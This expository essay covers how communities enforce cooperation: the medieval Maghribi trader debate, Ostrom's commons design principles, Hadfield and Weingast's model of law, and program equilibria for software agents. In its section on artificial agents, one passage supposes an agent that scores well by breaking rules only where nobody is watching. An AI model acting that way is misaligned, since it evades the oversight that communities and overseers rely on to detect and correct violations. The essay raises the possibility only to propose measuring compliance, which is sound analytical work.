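The historical evidence behind the model is weaker than the model itself. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. Some researchers also doubt that the law merchant existed as a legal code, according to Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*. Milgrom and colleagues themselves say that the fairs controlled who entered and left, and locked up merchants caught cheating there. They also accept that states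 later enforced contracts more cheaply. A court that can seize property saves merchants from having to check every partner.

### Letters between merchants

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean, offer a better test because much of their correspondence survives. It was preserved in the Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. A merchant in Egypt might send pepper to an agent in Sicily, who could steal the goods or lie about the price. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders formed a "coalition" in which an agent who cheated one merchant could no longer expect work from the others.

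A merchant who lost nothing to a cheat can still have reason not to hire him, because keeping him honest costs more. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth $100. An agent with a good name expects future work worth $150 from the whole group, so he stays honest. A known cheat expects only $60, from the one merchant willing to hire him. That merchant would have to offer him at least $40 more to keep him honest, so it is cheaper to hire somebody else. Nobody needs to punish merchants who hire cheats. But this works only if each merchant expects the others to turn the cheat away. If merchants expect the others to hire him, his prospects are as good as anyone's and they have no reason to avoid him. Either expectation can be self-sustaining, as the folk theorem would suggest.

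Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reply that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. Greif, in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, says his critics retreated from calling the legal system the main means of enforcement in 2008 to writing in 2012 that the evidence was too thin to say how much it mattered. This is his account of his opponents, but it shows how narrow the disagreement has become. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, agrees that the traders went to court for various purposes and says he always held this view. The two sides still dispute whether courts could make a distant agent honest, and they have argued over five cases in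 the letters.

Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem faced rumours that he had embezzled money from a Maghribi elder. Edwards and Ogilvie say that someone had accused him in a court of law. Greif answers that the original uses the word *majlis*, which means any place where people gather, and that Abūn complained that nobody would go into business with him. This is Greif's strongest case, but the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom he quotes in support, found that Abūn had little success in rebuilding his network even after he cleared his name.

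In the second case, Samḥūn ben Da'ud of Qayrawān, in Tunisia, complained that letters condemning him had reached everyone. Edwards and Ogilvie take this to mean everyone in Qayrawān, following a translation that reads "here to everyone". Greif replies that the translator added "here". He also argues that a reputation doesn't have to reach every trader, as long as merchants can find out about an agent before hiring him.

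The third and fourth cases depend on the merchants' motives, which are harder to establish from the letters. Around 1050 a trader in Palermo defended another merchant's agent and wrote that the quarrel worried everyone. Greif thinks they worried because an agent with a damaged reputation has less to lose by cheating. Edwards and Ogilvie think the agent was a semi-public representative of many merchants, who would then have had their own reasons to worry. Khallūf ben Mūsā, also in Palermo, sold a partner's pepper at a low price and his own at a higher one, then shared the gain although he had no legal obligation to. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that he wanted an easy end to a partnership that later finished in litigation. Greif points out that the litigation came twelve years later and concerned something else. That weakens their explanation, but it does not prove that Khallūf was thinking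 of his reputation.

Greif also cites figures on how rarely the Maghribis used outsiders. In his sample 2% of their agents were Muslims, and he counts at most ten Muslim agents and partners in his critics' examples, against at least 550 Maghribi ones. In Genoa, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18.3% of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. His theory predicts such a gap, because an outsider who expects no further work from the group has less reason to be honest. But the two percentages measure different things, since the Maghribi figure counts agents of another religion and the Genoese one measures the value handled by anyone from outside the city. A closer comparison is the share of traders who worked both as merchants and as agents, which was 71% among the Maghribis and 21% in Genoa. Greif expected this difference too, since an agent with goods of his own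 in other traders' hands has more to lose by cheating.

The fifth case shows how the others could take those goods. Around 1040 Ya'qūb ibn 'Allān of Fustat accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, his agent in Tunisia, of holding back the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā wrote that people had turned against him and that those who owed him money were conspiring to keep it. Edwards and Ogilvie connect the hostility to a separate legal claim and say the debts belonged to his father's estate. Greif replies that there was only one dispute, which they missed because the letter calls Ya'qūb by an honorific name, and that Yaḥyā was liable for his father's debts anyway. After going to court several times without getting his money, Ya'qūb threatened in his next appeal to denounce Yaḥyā to Jewish communities "in east and west". On this reading the court could not make Yaḥyā pay, but it let Ya'qūb make the accusation public,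 which also gave Yaḥyā's debtors an excuse to keep what they owed him before anyone had established that he had cheated.

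## The case for communities that govern themselves

Many villages that share a pasture or a canal have an agreed way of deciding whether someone has cheated before they punish him, which Yaḥyā's fellow traders lacked. Ostrom (1990) argued that the users of such a resource can write their own rules, watch each other and punish offenders, often better than a distant authority can. She doubted that their rules were the best possible, but the arrangements in her long-lived cases had survived droughts, floods and wars. The youngest was over a hundred years old and the oldest over a thousand.

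### Cows, water and mountain grass

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families there own their fields and gardens privately but share the forests and the high summer pastures. In 1483 the residents founded an association to regulate this common land. An outsider who bought a field got no right to the pasture, because the existing members decided whom to admit. A rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain in summer than he could feed through the winter, and the anthropologist Robert Netting found the villagers still enforcing it in the twentieth century. The local official who fines violators keeps half of the money. A family would gain little by hiding a cow, since its share of the summer's cheese depends on how many cows the villagers count at the start of the season.

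In Valencia, on Spain's dry Mediterranean coast, farmers have more to gain by cheating, because stolen water can save a crop. In 1435, 84 irrigators met to write down who could draw on two of the canals and what fines offenders would pay. When water is short, the farmers along a canal open their gates in a fixed order. Each takes what his crops need, provided he wastes none. Anyone who is not ready when the water arrives must wait for the next round, so a farmer whose turn is close stays near his gate, where he can easily watch the people ahead of him.

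The farmers on each canal elect a syndic, who must farm land on that canal. He and his ditch-riders patrol it, and he settles disputes and imposes fines. Anyone who objects can go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The syndics of seven canals hear the case in front of a crowd, without lawyers, and the syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

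Books of fines survive from Castellón, further up the coast, which had a similar system. Officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom uses these books to estimate how often people stole water. If the water came round every two weeks, each of about 1,000 households had some 25 chances to steal a year, or 25,000 in all. The guards and farmers reported about 200 thefts, which is 0.8%. Even if they missed three out of every four thefts, farmers took only about 3% of their chances to steal.

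Japanese villages held about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common between 1600 and 1867. The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three of them. Each village closed its mountain for most of the year, and the headman announced the day people could start to gather each plant, so anyone on the mountain at another time was obviously breaking the rules. Most of the villages hired "detectives", who patrolled on horseback in pairs. A detective who caught an occasional offender would ask for cash and sake, which he kept. The offender also lost his harvest and had to pay the village to get his tools and horse back. Penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence, and the village could ostracise or banish the worst offenders.

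### Eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful communities shared, but found none. Even neighbouring irrigation systems differ. In Murcia, each farmer gets a fixed time at the gate, so he knows when his turn will come but not how much water there will be. In Valencia, a farmer can take all the water he needs on his turn but cannot tell exactly when it will come. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom recalled struggling for weeks before she looked for something more general. She arrived at eight design principles, which villagers could follow without having them in mind.

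1. Clear boundaries. Members know who may use the resource and where it ends. Someone who holds back can then expect to benefit later, because strangers cannot take what he leaves.
2. Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to costs. People who do much of the work and get little of the harvest come to see the rules as unfair and stop following them.
3. A say in the rules. Most of the people whom a rule affects can help to change it. They see the resource every day, so they notice when a rule no longer fits.
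4. Monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them. Members who keep the rules can check that others are keeping them too.
5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start low and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Two members can read the same rule differently, and a prompt ruling keeps an honest disagreement from looking like cheating.
7. Freedom to organise. Outside officials do not overturn the community's rules. Where they might, any member who loses a vote can appeal to them, so the community can change its rules only when everyone agrees.
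8. Nested layers, for large resources. Small groups run their own parts, and a larger body handles what they share, such as the division of a river among canals.

### Knowing who belongs

A boundary around the users gives them lasting identities. In the Japanese villages, rights to the common land belonged to households, and each village carefully recorded how many households it had. A household could not split into two without the village's permission. Without this rule, a large family could have doubled its share by declaring itself two households. Computer scientists call this trick of one party posing as many a Sybil attack. Membership also gives people something to lose. An offender whom Törbel excluded from the pasture could not get back in by buying another field.

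Several critics think this principle of clear boundaries is too rigid. Herders in the African Sahel follow the rain, and neighbouring groups share overlapping zones or negotiate access when they need it. Ostrom replied that a boundary can move with the seasons and still be clear to the people who use it. Many herding peoples have a home territory, where they have priority, and a recognised claim to graze elsewhere when their own rains fail. She also accepted that it helps to define who may use a resource separately from where the resource ends, since the second can be less clear.

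### Guards who answer to the users

Monitoring is subject to the same second-order free-riding as punishment, and Ostrom's communities dealt with it in two ways. One was to pay the monitor out of the fines. In Castellón, the syndic received two-thirds of each fine and the accuser a third. The other was to arrange the work so that people watched each other in their own interest, as the farmers in Valencia do while they wait for water.

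Paying guards from fines can tempt them to invent offences, while a fixed wage can tempt them to stay at home. The Valencian farmers can complain to the syndic about either problem. They can also complain to the court about the syndic, who can lose his post if he distributes the water unfairly. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) cites Gautam and Shivakoti's comparison of two forests in Nepal, which shows what happens when users lack this control. In Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them from a contribution by every household, and checked how much timber they let people take. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards. The municipality had also banned taking anything from the forest, even the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected. Few people obeyed, the guards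 were ineffective, and overuse was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

Dhulikhel's failure doesn't count against Ostrom's theory, because its users had not written the rules. But users can also fail when left to themselves. At Chilika Lake in eastern India, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete for the catch in the 1990s. The two sides had no accessible way to settle who could fish where, and four people were shot in the conflict in 1999. The national government then stepped in to mediate.

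### Why a small penalty can be enough

The fines in Castellón came to a few pennies at most, far less than the value of a crop. Because *F* was so much smaller than *g*, no probability *p* satisfies *pF* ≥ *g*, so the fine alone cannot explain why farmers didn't steal water. Across all her long-lived cases, Ostrom also found that fines were rarely more than a small fraction of what an offender stood to gain.

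Ostrom's explanation is that most people's commitment is contingent. Like many of Fehr and Gächter's participants, they keep a costly rule only while they believe that most others are keeping it too. Suppose ten farmers share a canal and one of them steals water in a desperate week. One of the other nine will steal after seeing one theft go unpunished, another after seeing two, another after three, and so on. The first theft therefore leads to a second, and the second to a third, until all ten are stealing. If a guard fines the first thief a few pennies in front of the others, they can see that the rule still holds and have no reason to start stealing. Ostrom's chapter for Ingram and Hong describes the first penalty as mainly a source of information. The offender also learns that people are watching and that they still trust him.

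This would not stop someone who cares only about his own gain, so the penalties have to rise with repeated offences. Suppose guards catch one theft in five. The fine for the first two offences in a year is a few pennies, but a farmer caught a third time loses his place on the canal. If he steals at all 25 of his turns, the guards have about a 90% chance of catching him at least three times. If he steals once, in the worst week of a drought, he risks only the small fine. The heavy penalty falls on habitual thieves, while a farmer who lapses once stays in the system, keeps helping to maintain the canal, and still has something to lose.

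A low first penalty also limits the harm from mistakes. If guards wrongly accuse an honest farmer on 2% of his turns, he has about a 40% chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year, but only about a 1% chance of being falsely accused three times. A community that expelled people for a first offence would soon lose many of its honest members.

Sometimes the rule is wrong. A former detective in the village of Hirano told McKean that he once found thirty people cutting poles on the closed mountain, including the heads of leading households. They needed the poles to support their vegetables, and they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. They had to acknowledge the rule by paying a fine, in the form of a donation to the village school, but nobody treated them as thieves.

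The evidence for rising penalties is better in Japan than in Spain. In Castellón the fines varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the farmer's means. Some farmers were recorded as offenders more than five times in a year, but two-thirds of offenders were recorded only once. A few pennies and some embarrassment may usually have been enough to stop them from stealing again, or the guards may have missed their later thefts.

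### A test on other cases

Cox and colleagues collected 91 studies relevant to the principles and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), with an average of 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33. Much of the criticism therefore came from argument rather than fieldwork. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles were at least as favourable as the 60 that did, which is evidence against the concern that researchers found the principles because they were looking for them.

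The review also coded 77 individual cases by whether the users had managed the resource successfully and which principles they had followed. The table is calculated from these counts and, like the review, splits three of the principles in two.

| Feature | Successes among cases with it | Successes among cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundary around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundary around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
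| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help make the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Freedom to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
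| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Communities with monitors did much better than communities without them, but ten of the 42 with monitors still failed. Where the monitors answered to the users, only one in 28 failed. Knowing who the users are also seems to matter more than knowing exactly where the resource ends. The evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker than the evidence for accountable monitors or for knowing who the users are. These comparisons are rough because few case studies covered every principle, so each row draws on a different set of cases.

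Cox and colleagues proposed a revised list that splits three of the principles in two and leaves the other five unchanged. It separates the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource, the fit with local conditions from the balance of costs and benefits, and watching the users from watching the resource. The last distinction matters because users who do not know how many fish are left cannot tell whether their limits are too generous.

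### Selection and causation

Long-lived communities alone can't show how often self-government works, because a village whose rules collapsed in 1500 may have left no records. Ostrom knew this and checked that her principles were missing from failed communities as well as present in successful ones. In *Reformulating the Commons* (2000), she wrote that many local communities had done well for long periods while others had failed to prevent overuse. The review also includes many failures, but only from places a researcher thought worth writing about. It is therefore better evidence of what separates successes from failures than of how likely a new community is to succeed.

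Success may also produce the rules, or a third factor may produce both. Agrawal and Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India, found that those with guards were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Singleton and Taylor argue that Ostrom's successful groups could set up good rules because they were communities of people who depended on each other and could hurt each other. Cleaver describes villages in western Zimbabwe where people preferred to spend their time reaching agreement rather than imposing penalties. On this view, strangers who copied the rules would not get the same results.

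Coleman and Steed's larger statistical study of 130 forests in a dozen countries supports Ostrom's account of monitoring. Local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to watch what others took, and forests monitored this way were in better condition. This fits the idea that people guard what they expect to keep using. But these are correlations, and governments may have recognised harvesting rights mainly where the forests were already healthy.

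Experiments can avoid the problem, because the researcher decides which groups may talk and which may punish. The title of *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) refers to Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. In the experiments, groups shared a resource in the laboratory under one of three arrangements. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, but could not enforce what they agreed. Others could punish each other repeatedly but could not talk. The rest talked once and could then punish each other. No outsider enforced anything, and the researchers concluded that self-governance is possible.

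Janssen, Lee and Tyson report that experimenters have found effects of both talk and punishment in a variety of social dilemmas, although standard theory predicts none. Punishment's effect on earnings is less certain, because the group has to subtract the fines and the money spent imposing them. If punishment leads a group to earn 20 more from its resource, but members spend 5 on imposing fines and lose 18 in paying them, the group is 3 worse off. In some later experiments with shared resources, punishment did not raise earnings unless participants could also talk. One likely reason is that participants who talk can agree on how much is too much to take, and then punish the same people for the same thing.

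### Unequal villages and large resources

A community can look after its pasture well and still treat some of its members badly. Törbel's winter rule gave the most summer grazing to the families with the most hay. Some of the Japanese villages let almost every household vote and use the common land, while others reserved these rights for fewer households. Ostrom accepted that a local elite sometimes writes the rules for its own benefit. She regarded this as a breach of her principles and expected people who bear the costs without the benefits to stop complying. Cleaver and other critics answer that an assembly can exist on paper while powerful families or officials run it. The review cannot settle this disagreement, because it counted a case as a success if the users managed the environment well over the long term, regardless of who got the harvest. Folk theorems also give little reason to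 expect that an unfair arrangement must break down.

Critics have also asked whether village rules can work for larger groups. Markets seem to weaken cooperation even in small groups. Bardhan found less cooperation in South Indian irrigation communities with closer links to towns and markets, and Cinner and McClanahan found signs of overfishing on reefs near a market in Papua New Guinea. People who can earn a living elsewhere lose less if the group excludes them. Communities may also adapt too slowly. As wages rose in Switzerland, villages that required unanimity to change their rules adjusted more slowly than other villages.

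Ostrom's answer to the problem of size was polycentric governance, in which many local and larger decision-making bodies each keep some independence. In Valencia, the ditch-riders watch the farmers on their own canal, so nobody has to keep track of every farmer on the river. The seven syndics meet to decide when to bring in the rules for low water. In Murcia, which has about thirty irrigation communities, officials put the names of all the syndics and inspectors into two bowls and draw a new court every month, so that no canal controls it for long.

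Cox and colleagues did not examine large systems that communities do not run, but they think several of the principles could apply to them, including the balance of costs and benefits and the settlement of disputes. They also think communities probably cannot solve large environmental problems alone. Some communities already rely on an outside court when they deal with each other. In northern New Mexico, irrigation communities still share water under agreements that territorial probate courts reached more than a century ago.

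## The case for law as a way to coordinate punishment

A court can be useful even if it has nobody to enforce its rulings. People who are ready to punish a cheat may disagree about who has cheated, and a public ruling lets them act against the same person at the same time. On this view, an institution's main job is to settle what counts as an offence, while ordinary people punish the offenders. The judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model also had no police, but the traders already agreed on what cheating was. Hadfield and Weingast (2011) drop the assumption of prior agreement in *What is Law?*.

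### A merchant and two buyers

Suppose a grain merchant sells to a baker and a brewer every week. Each buyer pays 10 in advance for grain worth 15 to him, and the merchant spends 5 to deliver it properly. In any week there is a 20% chance that the merchant can save the 5 at a given buyer's expense, by using a slow cart or sending damp sacks. The baker can dry a damp sack beside his oven but has no use for late grain, while the brewer can wait a few days but has no use for damp grain. Neither the merchant nor the other buyer can tell in advance what a given buyer will regard as cheating.

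The buyers' only weapon is to stay away for a week. The merchant earns 5 on a proper sale, and next week's money counts for 0.8 of this week's (δ = 0.8). Losing one buyer for a week therefore costs him 4, which is less than the 5 he saves by cheating. Losing both costs him 8. With a price *P* and a delivery cost *c*, a joint boycott deters him and a lone one does not when

δ(*P* − *c*) < *c* < 2δ(*P* − *c*).

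The buyers don't care what happens to each other. Each expects to make 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 a week even from a merchant who cheats whenever he can, so boycotting him for a week costs a buyer 2. A boycott won't recover the money the baker paid for late grain, and the brewer has lost nothing. They could promise to boycott whenever either of them feels cheated, but if the merchant can't predict what will make them feel cheated, he can't avoid doing it.

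### A public list of offences

Now suppose the village elders announce a list of wrongful conduct but cannot force anyone to act on it. If the merchant commits a listed offence against either buyer, both stay away the following week. The merchant knows the list too, so he avoids those offences.

The brewer joins a boycott over the baker's late grain because refusing to buy from the merchant shows that he still supports the list. If he keeps buying, the baker and the merchant conclude that he no longer thinks the list is worth defending. The baker then stops boycotting too, and the merchant can send damp grain without being punished. The brewer gives up 2 this week to keep his protection in later weeks.

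The value of that protection depends on how well the list matches his own complaints. Let *r* be the share of the conduct he regards as cheating that the elders also classify as wrongful. The list then saves him 0.2 × 15 × *r* = 3*r* a week on average. Starting next week, this is worth 3*r* × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 12*r*, so he gains by boycotting if *r* is more than 1/6. If a buyer values the grain at *V* and the merchant has a chance to cheat him with probability θ, the condition is

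*r* > [(1 − δ)/δ] × [(1 − θ)*V* − *P*]/(θ*V*).

A patient buyer, or one who faces frequent cheating, will therefore defend a list that matches his complaints less well.

Starting the first boycott is harder. In Hadfield and Weingast's sequence, one buyer stays away for two weeks and announces which list he is following, and the other joins in the second week if the list suits him. If the baker goes first, he gives up 2 this week and 2 next week, worth 3.6 today. If the brewer joins with probability *p*, and the list covers a share *r* of the baker's complaints, the baker gains an average of 3*pr* a week from the third week, worth 9.6*pr* today. He therefore needs *pr* to exceed 0.375. If he thinks the brewer is as likely to join as not, the list must cover more than 75% of his own complaints. If he puts the chance below 37.5%, even a list covering all of them is not enough. He must also avoid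 a list that suits him so well that the brewer won't join.

### Why the list has to resemble law

Hadfield and Weingast argue that these conditions favour features that legal philosophers associate with the rule of law, even though nobody in the model values fairness for its own sake.

The rules have to be clear. Suppose the list forbids late delivery, and the grain due on Monday arrives on Monday afternoon. If only the baker considers this an offence, the baker stays away alone, fails to deter the merchant, and wrongly concludes that the brewer has abandoned the list. Somebody must therefore have the final word on doubtful cases. The rules must also be general, because the elders don't know the details of either trade and cannot foresee every dispute. A record of past offences is enough only if the buyers can work out from it how the elders would judge a new case. The list must also cover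 offences against both buyers, because the brewer would have no reason to help enforce rules that protected only bakers.

Stability matters because the brewer gives up 2 now in return for protection later. If the elders might rewrite the list next month, he has little reason to do so. He would also expect little protection if the chief elder were the baker's brother and decided cases by favour. Even without favouritism, a ruling that depends on who is judging is hard to predict, so neither buyer's own judgement can serve as the list.

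The proof covers one seller and two buyers who all interpret the list the same way. It shows that a clear, stable list can support a boycott if it suits both buyers well enough. The argument for impartial judges is less formal, and Hadfield and Weingast did not work out how much ambiguity would make the arrangement fail.

### Outlaws in Iceland

Hadfield and Weingast cite medieval Iceland as an example of a legal order without a central enforcer. From about 930 until the 1260s, Iceland had no king or police. Free men met each summer at an assembly called the Althing, where an elected lawspeaker recited a third of the laws every year. The courts could declare a man an outlaw. Nobody was then allowed to feed him, shelter him or take him abroad, and anyone could kill him without penalty. The man who brought the case had to carry out the sentence himself, with whatever help he could find.

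Medieval Iceland was close to Hadfield and Weingast's model, because a public body decided what was wrongful and private people imposed the penalties. The system lasted about three centuries, which is good evidence that law can work without a central enforcer. It is weaker evidence for their account of why people join in punishment. Helping an outlaw was itself an offence, so an Icelander had reason to shun him even if he did not care whether the law survived. Hadfield and Weingast deliberately leave out such penalties for failing to punish. Enforcement also depended on private power. A plaintiff needed the support of a strong chieftain, and a poor man might do better to hand his claim to someone stronger. By the thirteenth century a few families had taken over most of the chieftaincies and were fighting each other, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian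 king.

### Police and judges must also choose to act

A state with police faces a version of the same problem. The economist Kaushik Basu asks why a new law should change anyone's behaviour when it is only "ink on paper". His example is a driver on a German autobahn who slows down from 120 kilometres an hour when the government introduces a limit of 100 during the 1973 oil crisis. The traditional explanation is that the law changed the game by adding a fine, as the court did with the caps.

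But the driver can still drive at 120, and the police could have stopped him before the law existed. The fine matters only if an officer decides to collect it. Suppose the effort of stopping a car is a loss of 1 to the officer, and his superior will impose a loss of 3 on him if he lets speeding drivers go. He will then stop the car. The superior must also have a reason to discipline him. Perhaps a minister will ask questions, and she may do so only because she expects voters to care. The limit works if they all expect one another to do their part, but the same law has no effect if each expects the rest to ignore violations.

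The state's power therefore rests on beliefs that support each other. *The republic of beliefs* (Basu, 2015) uses this idea to address a common complaint in developing economies, that laws look good on paper but nobody implements them. The argument also weakens the contrast between an outside enforcer and a self-governing community, because Hobbes's sovereign needs officers who expect each other to obey. But it doesn't explain why people take their cue from a statute rather than a priest or a newspaper. Hadfield and Weingast's list of features is one possible answer. They also think that knowing what others will do is not enough when punishing leaves the punisher worse off, so the buyers in their model need a private reason to join in.

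### What artificial agents would have to do

The model assumes only that the merchant and the buyers pursue their own payoffs, so in principle any of them could be software. An artificial agent in the merchant's place would have to notice that two customers had stayed away, attribute this to last week's slow cart and not to its prices, and change how it delivers. Hadfield uses the term "normative competence" for this ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular conduct, and adjust. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them, includes normatively competent agents among its goals. It warns that agents that take over human roles without this competence may strain and eventually break the norms that people maintain.

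Researchers could measure an agent's competence by comparing its results with those of an agent that knew the local rules from the start. But an agent might score well by breaking rules only where nobody is looking. Supporters of the approach therefore want a second property, compliance. They would measure it by counting the agent's punishable acts, including those that nobody punishes, and subtracting the number that the community's rules would lead to.

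An agent that can learn a rule only by breaking it will do some damage first, so supporters also want institutions that machines can consult before they act. Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local politician messages it to urge that it drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. The retailers' trade association could set up what the proposal calls a Model Specification Institution. Panels of citizens, experts or jurors, chosen independently of the AI developers, would write down the association's standards and judge sample cases that developers could use to train their agents. A written rule against yielding to political pressure might settle this request. If the politician instead accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent needs to know whether a court has confirmed the accusation, and could send a query before acting. Harder questions would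 go to a human jury or to a program that predicts the jury's verdict. The institution would regularly check the program's predictions against real verdicts.

The agent also has to know which institution's answers the community follows. In *Normative Modules* (2024), an agent built on a language model used other agents' responses to learn to ignore an institution that the community did not follow.

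Many developers try to train good values into a model before they release it. Supporters of classification institutions think such training cannot replace these institutions, because nobody can write instructions for every situation an agent will meet. When a contract leaves something out, people fall back on laws and customs, but these have gaps too. Until a court or community rules on a new kind of case, there may be no settled answer to train on. Rules also differ between places and change over time, as when a legislature makes seat belts compulsory. This argument is strong against values that stay frozen after training, but weaker against a model that has learned general values and can look up the current law. With such a model, the remaining disagreement is mostly about who should have the authority to settle questions the law leaves unclear.

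Artificial agents would have to punish as well as obey. If the baker and the brewer use software that buys on price alone, the merchant can cheat either of them without losing a customer. Hadfield would make some of this punishment a legal duty. Under her proposal for registering advanced AI models, the state would penalise commercial buyers who failed to check that a model was registered. She suggests a similar duty for anyone who deals with an artificial agent. If the state revoked an agent's registration, its customers would have to stop dealing with it, which would put it out of business. Customers would carry out most of the punishment, but the state would still have to punish those who did not check.

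### Free riders and bad rules

One objection is that the model works only because it assumes people are willing to punish. Hadfield and Weingast make a similar complaint about other accounts of law, which they say rely on either an authority that can impose penalties or a natural taste for fairness. Their own buyers punish out of self-interest, but the brewer has this interest only because the boycott fails without him. If the merchant had a hundred customers and a boycott by sixty was enough to deter him, the brewer could keep buying and leave the boycott to others, which is second-order free-riding again. Hadfield and Weingast expect that he would still accept some loss to support the boycott, since his absence would weaken the others' confidence in the rules, but they have not shown that this would be enough to make him join.

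The brewer's incentive to boycott also depends on the baker drawing a drastic conclusion from one missed boycott. If the baker assumed that the brewer had run out of grain, and gave him another chance, the brewer would lose less by continuing to buy. If neither buyer expects the other to boycott, neither has a reason to start. The model therefore shows only that it is possible for self-interested people to enforce a public rule together.

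People can also coordinate on bad rules. The brewer would defend a list that ignored up to five-sixths of his complaints, because he is still better off with it than with no list. People whose help the others don't need may get no protection. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of a market with two elite buyers and a peasant. If the elite buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the rules may treat the seller's conduct as wrongful only when the victim is an elite buyer. Basu's mutually supporting beliefs could likewise sustain a police force in which everyone takes bribes.

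An artificial agent that is good at detecting sanctions would also learn discriminatory rules. If customers in a town boycott any shop that serves a minority, the agent would learn to turn the minority away. Supporters of normative competence answer that citizens must keep democratic control of the institutions that classify conduct, and that an agent should be able to distinguish accidental violations of a norm from deliberate ones meant to contest it. Neither safeguard follows from the model, which requires a rule to satisfy only the people who enforce it through punishment.

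## The case for building cooperation into artificial agents

So far, an agent deciding whether to cooperate has had to rely on its partner's record or the threat of a penalty, because it could not see how the partner would decide. Software sometimes has better options. A program can read another program's code before choosing, or deal with an exact copy of itself. Two programs can hand a decision to a third, or sign a contract that changes their payoffs. Developers can also train an agent to value what others receive. If these methods work, artificial agents may need identity and punishment much less than people do.

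### Programs that read each other

Suppose Bill and Rose will meet only once, and each submits a program that decides whether to give or keep the caps. Each program can read the other's source code before it moves. Bill's program follows this rule: "Give if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise keep." If Rose submits the same program, both give and each player gets 2. If she submits anything else, Bill's program keeps, and she gets 1 at best. Neither player can gain by being the only one to switch programs, so mutual giving is an equilibrium even in a single meeting.

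Bill could break an ordinary promise and keep his cap, but he can't go back on his word once he has submitted the program. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee described this program in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz built a general theory of such "program equilibria" in 2004.

Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding one comment to a copy of the program, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make the original defect against the copy. Two programmers who both want to cooperate will therefore fail if they write the same idea in slightly different code.

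### Proving or simulating what the other will do

A more robust program would judge the other by its behaviour, not by how its code is written. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, did this with mathematical proofs, for agents with unlimited computing time. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs with limited computing time. Their program DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") searches for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. No program can exploit it, as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

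When two of these programs meet, they cooperate if *k* is large enough. The proof search seems circular, because the first program has to prove that the second will prove that the first will prove something, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

The programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let X be the statement "both programs cooperate." If a short enough proof of X exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The proof system can prove this from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. So the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

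The same reasoning shows that a program that looks kinder can fail to cooperate with a copy of itself. CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If X is now "both programs defect", a short proof of X would make both defect, so X is provable and two CUPODs defect against each other. A well-meaning designer could easily choose the wrong program.

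DUPOC also cooperates only with agents whose cooperation it can verify. This gives other designers a reason to write code that is easy to analyse, but it rules out cooperation with most of today's agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

Running the other program to see what it does is easier. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that, with a small probability ε, gives without checking. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program does in the simulation. If two copies meet, the simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but at every step the chain has a chance ε of ending with a gift. Each program further up then copies that gift, so both programs always end up giving. At ε = 0.1 the chain contains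 nine simulations on average.

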